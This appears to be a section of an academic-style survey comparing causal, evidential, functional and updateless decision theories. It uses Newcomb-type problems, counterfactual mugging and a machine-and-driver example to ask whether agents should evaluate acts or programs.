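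But nobody can satisfy both of this theory's recommendations, because a machine whose code reliably pays doesn't keep the money. That isn't a problem for the engineer, because she is choosing code. The machine, however, is choosing what to do in the city, and there the global theory gives the same advice as CDT. So the theory can account for the engineer's reasons, but it isn't a compromise on the question that divides the two sides.

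### Acts, policies and whole agents

Cole Wyeth divides the subject into three theories that make progressively weaker assumptions. *Action theory* is about which act would be best, with the decision-maker treated as separate from the rest of the world and its internal workings left out. *Policy theory* is about which policy would be best, given that other people may find out an agent's policy and react to it. *Agent theory* is about what to build, with the agent treated as a physical part of the world. Bounded optimality belongs to agent theory.

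Wyeth counts CDT as an action theory and FDT as a policy theory. EDT can be either, depending on which of Everitt, Leike and Hutter's extensions one uses. It seems silly to Wyeth to argue about whether CDT or EDT is better, because they simplify the same problem to different degrees. Action theory simplifies the most and has by far the most applications, including programs that play games and control robots. Wyeth knows of no practical use for policy theory, and finds it odd to assume that the world has access to an agent's policy but not its program.

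This is a sensible guide to which theory to use for a given job. If a machine will never meet anyone who can forecast its behavior, its designer loses nothing by using action theory. But this guide doesn't settle the desert case, because everyone agrees about the facts. A defender of CDT includes the driver's forecast in her model, but thinks it stopped being relevant to the machine's choice once the machine had its ride.

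Kenny Easwaran classifies decision theories by the point or points of intervention whose causal role they treat as relevant to rationality. An act has causes in the agent, such as a decision and the character or algorithm that produced it. We can imagine changing only the act, or changing one of its causes and whatever follows from that change. An older LessWrong post, *Decision Theory*, similarly distinguishes agents that treat themselves as setting their actions from agents that treat themselves as setting their "innards", the circuitry between their senses and their actions. Easwaran notes that some theories count several points of intervention as relevant, and that different notions of rationality may then conflict in a way that can't be resolved.

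### Where to intervene

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, turn this idea into formulas. Their graphs contain a variable *D* for the agent's decision and another, here called *R*, for the *decision rule* that produces it. The rule determines how the decision depends on what the agent observes, so in a problem with one decision it is simply the agent's policy. An accurate forecast depends on *R*. If *o* is what the agent has observed and *U* is its utility, the three theories calculate the following:

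EDT: E(*U* | *D* = *d*, *o*)

CDT: E(*U* | do(*D* = *d*), *o*)

FDT: E(*U* | do(*R* = *r*))

In the city, *o* is the ride. CDT sets *D* directly, which cuts its connection to *R* and leaves the forecast unchanged, so paying is worth $999,000 and keeping the money is worth $1,000,000. FDT leaves out *o* and sets *R*, which changes both the forecast and the decision. Paying is then worth $989,010 and keeping the money $10,000, as in the engineer's calculation.

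FDT's formula differs from CDT's in two ways, and MacDermott and colleagues stress that changing *D* to *R* isn't enough. Suppose the machine compares policies but takes its ride as given. If its policy is to refuse, the driver must have misread it, and the machine ends up with $1,000,000. If its policy is to pay, the machine ends up with $999,000. So it still refuses, because it evaluates the policies with the information it has now. The slogan that CDT judges acts and FDT judges policies therefore covers only one of the two differences.

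MacDermott and colleagues call a theory *updateless* if it evaluates rules and ignores the observation, and *updateful* if it evaluates decisions and uses the observation. They also separate two notions of causation. Imagine a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin with identical source code. If "changing my rule" means physically changing what my copy of the code does, my twin's behavior stays the same. If it means supposing that this code works differently wherever anyone runs it, my twin's behavior changes too. FDT uses this second, logical notion. Combining the options gives six theories:

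| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Leave the $1,000 | Take both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Take both | Take both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Leave the $1,000 | Take both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | Defect |
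| FDT | Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | Cooperate |

A machine running updateless CDT pays the driver, and the theory doesn't need logical causation to get this result because the driver could read the machine's code. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett defends a close relative called *policy-based causal decision theory*. It also disregards certain observations, which Barnett argues is an advantage when an agent has to give reliable assurances, as the machine does to the driver.

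A theory of this kind has to specify when the policy comes into existence, a question Barnett also takes up. Suppose the driver copied the machine's code on Monday. If we imagine different code on Sunday, his forecast changes and paying looks best. If we imagine different code on Tuesday, his copy stays the same and keeping the money looks best. FDT avoids the problem because it evaluates a mathematical function, which has no date.

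However, nobody knows how an agent could find out what FDT requires it to know. An agent that follows EDT can learn the probabilities it needs by watching similar agents. One that follows CDT could run a randomized trial that assigns acts to agents in a way no predictor could foresee, and one that follows updateless CDT could run a trial that assigns rules. MacDermott and colleagues can't describe an experiment, even in principle, that would reveal what happens when a function has a different output. They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, because it needs only observations and seems to disagree with FDT only in problems that may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

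The graphs show clearly what each theory holds fixed, but not which theory is right. In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz also warns against reading "do" as a word for choosing. "Do" is a technical term for an event, separate from the act, that sets the act's value, and such an event may not be available every time someone has a real choice. When the machine pays in the ordinary way, its code produces the payment, and nothing cuts the connection between them.

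### Advice and design

Demski describes three ways to think about the purpose of decision theory, which correspond very roughly to Wyeth's three theories. On the *advice stance*, the theorist imagines someone with certain beliefs, goals and available acts, and recommends an act. Demski calls that situation a *decision-point*. On the *design stance*, the theorist has a procedure that returns an act for any decision-point, and asks how well things will go if someone uses it. On the *naturalist stance*, the theorist looks at agents as they occur in the world and asks what makes many decisions the decisions of one agent.

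For Wyeth, these are separate fields. Demski thinks they are views of the same field, and that they constrain each other. In particular, he thinks that people on the advice stance treat a decision-point as a whole decision problem, and that this is a mistake. He defines a decision problem as a function:

decision procedure → (utility, history of the world)

The function's result can depend on chance and on what the procedure would do at one or more decision points, but not on the procedure's code. The desert case fits this definition if the driver bases his forecast on what the procedure would do in the city. The function then returns an average of $989,010 for a procedure that answers "pay".

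With a function like this, we can check whether an agent's beliefs would be true of agents like it. Demski calls a problem *calibrated* for a procedure if the beliefs of an agent that follows the procedure would be true of such agents. In the smoking lesion case, suppose that half of people have the lesion, and that 80% of them smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. A smoker then has an 80% chance of having the lesion. But if everyone followed CDT, everyone would smoke, and only half of smokers would have the lesion. A follower of CDT is therefore mistaken if she believes that 80% of smokers like her have it. Demski concludes that nobody can put her into the problem as described, and that it is unfair to misinform an agent and then criticize its choice.

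Demski thinks the empty-box case in the transparent Newcomb problem is fine, although an agent that would leave the $1,000 hardly ever faces it, because we can run any procedure through the problem and calculate what happens. We can do this only if the predictor is described carefully. If she simply forecasts what the agent will do, a program that takes both boxes when the large one is full and leaves the $1,000 when it is empty will always prove her wrong. MacDermott and colleagues draw this version as a loop in which the decision and the forecast affect each other. They remove the loop by making forecasts depend on the agent's rule, for example on what it would do if it saw a full box.

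*Observation calibration*, one of Demski's two definitions of calibration, requires an agent's beliefs after an observation to match the worlds in which that observation really occurs. A machine that believes it has had a ride meets this standard, because the belief is true in every world where the ride takes place. Before giving the ride, the driver can still ask what the machine would do in the city.

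*Subjective-state calibration* requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate on average across all consultations of its procedure. A machine that was certain it had been given a ride would fail, because it would be wrong every time the driver consulted its procedure only to predict its choice. It should believe that it *seems* to be in the city. If the machine pays, the driver consults its procedure once per trip and the machine faces the real choice on 99% of trips, so its confidence that the choice is real should be 0.99/1.99, or about 50%. This calculation counts consultations the way thirders count wakings in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Halvers would count differently, and Demski considers it a drawback that the definition requires choosing between the two methods.

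A CDT machine that thinks it might be in the driver's test has an ordinary causal reason to pay, so subjective-state calibration suits theories that update. Demski leans toward observation calibration, which suits UDT, because it seems to cover more problems, though he could imagine deciding that the two definitions cover the same ones. He argues that if we accept observation calibration and score procedures by their average utility on a whole problem, leaving the $1,000 is simply better, and the defender of CDT can't say that she was answering a different question.

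Demski's argument depends mostly on the second of those conditions. Calibration determines which problems are a fair test, but not how to score the answers. In the same formal setting, we could score each answer by what it brings about given the beliefs at that decision-point. Paying would then score $999,000 and keeping the money $1,000,000. A defender of CDT can accept Demski's definition of a decision problem, agree that the smoking lesion is a bad test of her theory, and still reject the averaging. To persuade her, Demski needs a reason why the machine should choose by the average once it has learned how things turned out.

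She can also question the demand for calibration. Demski quotes David Lewis, who wanted decision theory to be able to advise people who are somewhat irrational, at least about themselves. Demski replies that nobody deliberately designs flaws into an agent. That is true of engineers, but people who ask for advice already have flaws. Demski grants that calibration is an idealization and would eventually like to replace it with guarantees about what an agent can learn from experience.

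When a procedure doesn't fit a problem's description, Demski usually counts that in the procedure's favor, because its designer needn't worry about the mistakes it would make there. Barnett points out that someone deciding what to program into an AI may dismiss a problem the AI would never face in practice, but someone looking for a theory of ideal rationality may not. Demski has a stronger reason than rarity to set aside the smoking lesion, since the problem's description is false of the agent in it. In *Bomb*, however, one left-taker in a trillion trillion does find the bomb, so a theory of ideal rationality has to deal with that agent by Barnett's standard or Demski's.

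### Decisions that work against each other

Demski's other argument comes from the naturalist stance. The parts of an animal generally serve common purposes. For example, a shark's skin helps it glide through water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. Demski thinks an agent's decisions are similar, so good advice shouldn't set them against each other. One test he suggests is to check whether some other policy would be better for at least one of the decision-points a problem depends on and worse for none. If so, the agent is in conflict with itself.

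A variation on counterfactual mugging shows how this argument can work. Suppose the predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 however it lands. He also pays the agent $10,000 if he forecasts that it would have paid after the other result, and he is never wrong. A program that always pays gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, while one that always refuses gets nothing. But once the coin has landed heads, paying can't affect a forecast about tails, so CDT recommends refusing. The same reasoning applies after tails. The agent after heads and the agent after tails are like two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though they are the same agent.

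Defenders of CDT could reply, as they do in Newcomb's problem, that refusing leaves the agent $100 richer whatever the predictor has forecast. But that reply is harder to accept here, because the two possible agents have the same goals and both would be better off with the other policy.

The test has much less force in the cases that started the argument. In ordinary counterfactual mugging, paying is worse for the agent after tails and better after heads, so the test counts against neither policy. In the city, the machine makes only one decision, when it believes that it has had its ride, and given those beliefs keeping the money is best. The test therefore counts against some of CDT's recommendations without establishing UDT's.

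Demski allows for this by suggesting that an agent may be unsure what to care about, and that this uncertainty can include which way the coin really landed. An agent that wants money in the real world, and not in a world where the coin landed differently, may then refuse to pay. If the agent treats every fact as relevant to what it should care about, it should update fully, but if it is already certain what it values, it shouldn't update at all. Demski hasn't worked out the details. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* appeals to a similar idea, which Schmied describes as cooperating with one's past self. A defender of CDT could welcome both ideas, because they let her explain the machine's payment by what it cares about.

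### Whose prior?

Demski concedes that UDT has a drawback. An EDT agent needs only its beliefs and goals at the decision-point, and a CDT agent also needs some causal information. UDT needs the agent's earlier probabilities, its *prior*, which the problem doesn't supply. So each observation-calibrated problem has a best procedure, but UDT doesn't provide a single procedure that is best for all of them.

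In counterfactual mugging with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, UDT recommends paying after tails if heads had more than about a 1% chance, and refusing if it had less. A machine that has seen the coin land tails gives tails a probability of 1 in both cases, so it can't tell whether to pay unless it has kept a record of how likely heads used to be. Under CDT it doesn't need the record, because it should refuse in both cases.

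A policy's expected value also depends on whose prior is used to calculate it. In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski defined "UDT gets the most utility" as getting the highest expected value by UDT's own prior. That standard is clear, but two UDT agents with different priors can both meet it while giving opposite answers to the same request. If we use the engineer's prior, her mistakes will influence the machine long after it has discovered them. Suppose she was sure that the coin was fair, and the machine later finds out that it had tails on both sides. The policy that was best by her beliefs can still require the machine to pay, although no toss could have earned it the $10,000.

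Mathematical facts make this worse. Suppose the predictor uses a distant binary digit of π instead of a coin. An engineer who can't calculate the digit would treat its two values as equally likely and install code that pays. A prior that included every mathematical truth would give the losing digit a probability of 1, so the best policy under that prior is to refuse. Demski thinks that deciding which mathematical truths the prior should include is one of the main philosophical problems for people who accept UDT.

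One of his suggestions is to give the agent the prior along with its current beliefs at every decision-point, so that it always has the numbers it needs. A defender of CDT would still ask why the agent should use numbers it now knows to be out of date, and an answer would have to come from outside the definition of a decision problem.

### Preferences between acts and between programs

James Joyce proved a general representation theorem in his 1999 book on CDT. According to Barnett, it connects the overall requirement to maximize expected utility with constraints on an agent's individual beliefs and desires. Yudkowsky and Soares say the theorem is easy to adapt to FDT. If so, FDT would have the same kind of foundation as CDT.

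Schwarz doubts it, for two reasons. First, Joyce's theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when she supposes that she performs an act, but FDT has her suppose something mathematically impossible. Second, even if someone solved that problem, an agent who supposes that she performs an act should become certain that she performs it, and FDT has her suppose instead that her function recommends it. In the city, if the machine supposes that its function returns "keep the money", there is a 99% chance that the driver leaves it in the desert, where it has no money to keep, so the act it is evaluating has a probability of only 1%. Schwarz points out that FDT therefore violates the first two conditions in the statement of the theorem.

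Both problems disappear for the engineer. She could install any of the programs, so she supposes nothing impossible, and if she supposes that she installs one, she is certain that she has. Savage's theorem also seems to apply to her, with states of the world that specify how the driver would react to each program. If her preferences between programs satisfy the axioms, they have an expected-utility representation. Evaluating whole policies removes Schwarz's second difficulty, because "keep the money if you get a ride" can be a machine's policy even if it never gets a ride.

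But a theorem about the engineer's preferences between programs doesn't show that the machine should share them. A defender of CDT can accept that theorem for the engineer and apply Joyce's theorem to the machine. Schwarz asked Yudkowsky and Soares to specify which of CDT's conditions on preference they reject. An answer would be more informative than another theorem, because people could then discuss whether the rejected condition is plausible on its own, without relying on intuitions about how many boxes to take.

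### Which agents do best?

Yudkowsky and Soares measure decision theories by "utility achieved". *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* lists several meanings this phrase has in their paper. Sometimes they compare the utility agents get over their lives, sometimes the average utility an agent would get if it faced one problem repeatedly, and sometimes the utility it would get in worlds other than its own.

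Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, defends judging decision theories by their results. Greene thinks decision theorists should work like engineers when inventing theories and like scientists when testing them, much as a pharmaceutical researcher tests whether a drug works. Greene doesn't think success in one problem is enough. EDT's followers get rich in Newcomb's problem but not in the version with transparent boxes, so their success in the first doesn't vindicate EDT.

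In Newcomb's problem, the result of a randomized trial depends on whether the experimenter randomizes acts or programs. Suppose the experimenter waits until the predictor has filled or left empty each opaque box, then tosses a coin to decide who takes both boxes. Apart from chance variation, the two groups have the same share of full boxes, so those who take both earn $1,000 more on average. If the experimenter instead randomly assigns programs before the predictor reads them, programs that take only the opaque box earn $990,000 on average, and those that take both earn $11,000. Both experiments are well designed, but the first measures the effect of an act and the second the effect of a program, so defenders of either theory can cite a trial that favors their view.

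Asking which theory parents would want their daughter to follow isn't a neutral test either. MacAskill answers that it depends on what the parent knows. If a long-dead predictor has already filled the boxes and the parent can see their contents, she should hope that her daughter follows CDT and takes both. The engineer's outside view depends on timing in the same way. Before the trip, she wants code that pays. If she could replace the code after hearing that the machine had reached the city safely, she would want code that keeps the money. Someone who says that the best program is the one its principal would choose therefore has to specify *when* she would choose it. An earlier time favors FDT or UDT for much the same reason that a later one favors CDT.

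Yudkowsky and Soares try to compare decision theories evenly by considering only fair problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior. Schwarz asks what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT, and EDT's defenders will call that the correct standard. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair. Schwarz sees roughly how "depends" could be read so that FDT's followers do better in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

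Demski's definition of a decision problem suggests a more precise criterion. The results in a problem can depend on a procedure's answers but not on its code, so two procedures that give the same answers always get the same results. This excludes problems in which someone burns FDT's followers at the stake for following FDT, or rewards them for it. One of Schwarz's readers had defended excluding such cases, arguing that no theory can protect its followers from being punished for having started with it.

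The criterion still admits the case that troubled Yudkowsky and Soares, in which someone copies an agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does, because the punishment depends on how an agent acts and not on its code. Someone could build a similar problem against CDT, or against UDT with a particular prior, just as Rubinstein could find an opponent for every program. So even among problems that are fair in Demski's sense, no procedure does at least as well as every other procedure on every problem.

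One could rule out copies too, but many of the problems FDT's defenders favor depend on copies and simulations. A ban would have to distinguish a predictor who simulates whichever agent she meets from one who always simulates the same agent. That distinction seems reasonable, since only the first predictor treats all agents alike. It would also allow Newcomb's problem, and a defender of CDT would still object to that for the reason Lewis gave.

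An engineer can choose a program without defining fairness. She has to estimate how often the machine will meet drivers who read code, drivers who rescue everyone, and people with grudges against particular programs, then choose the code that does best in that mixture.
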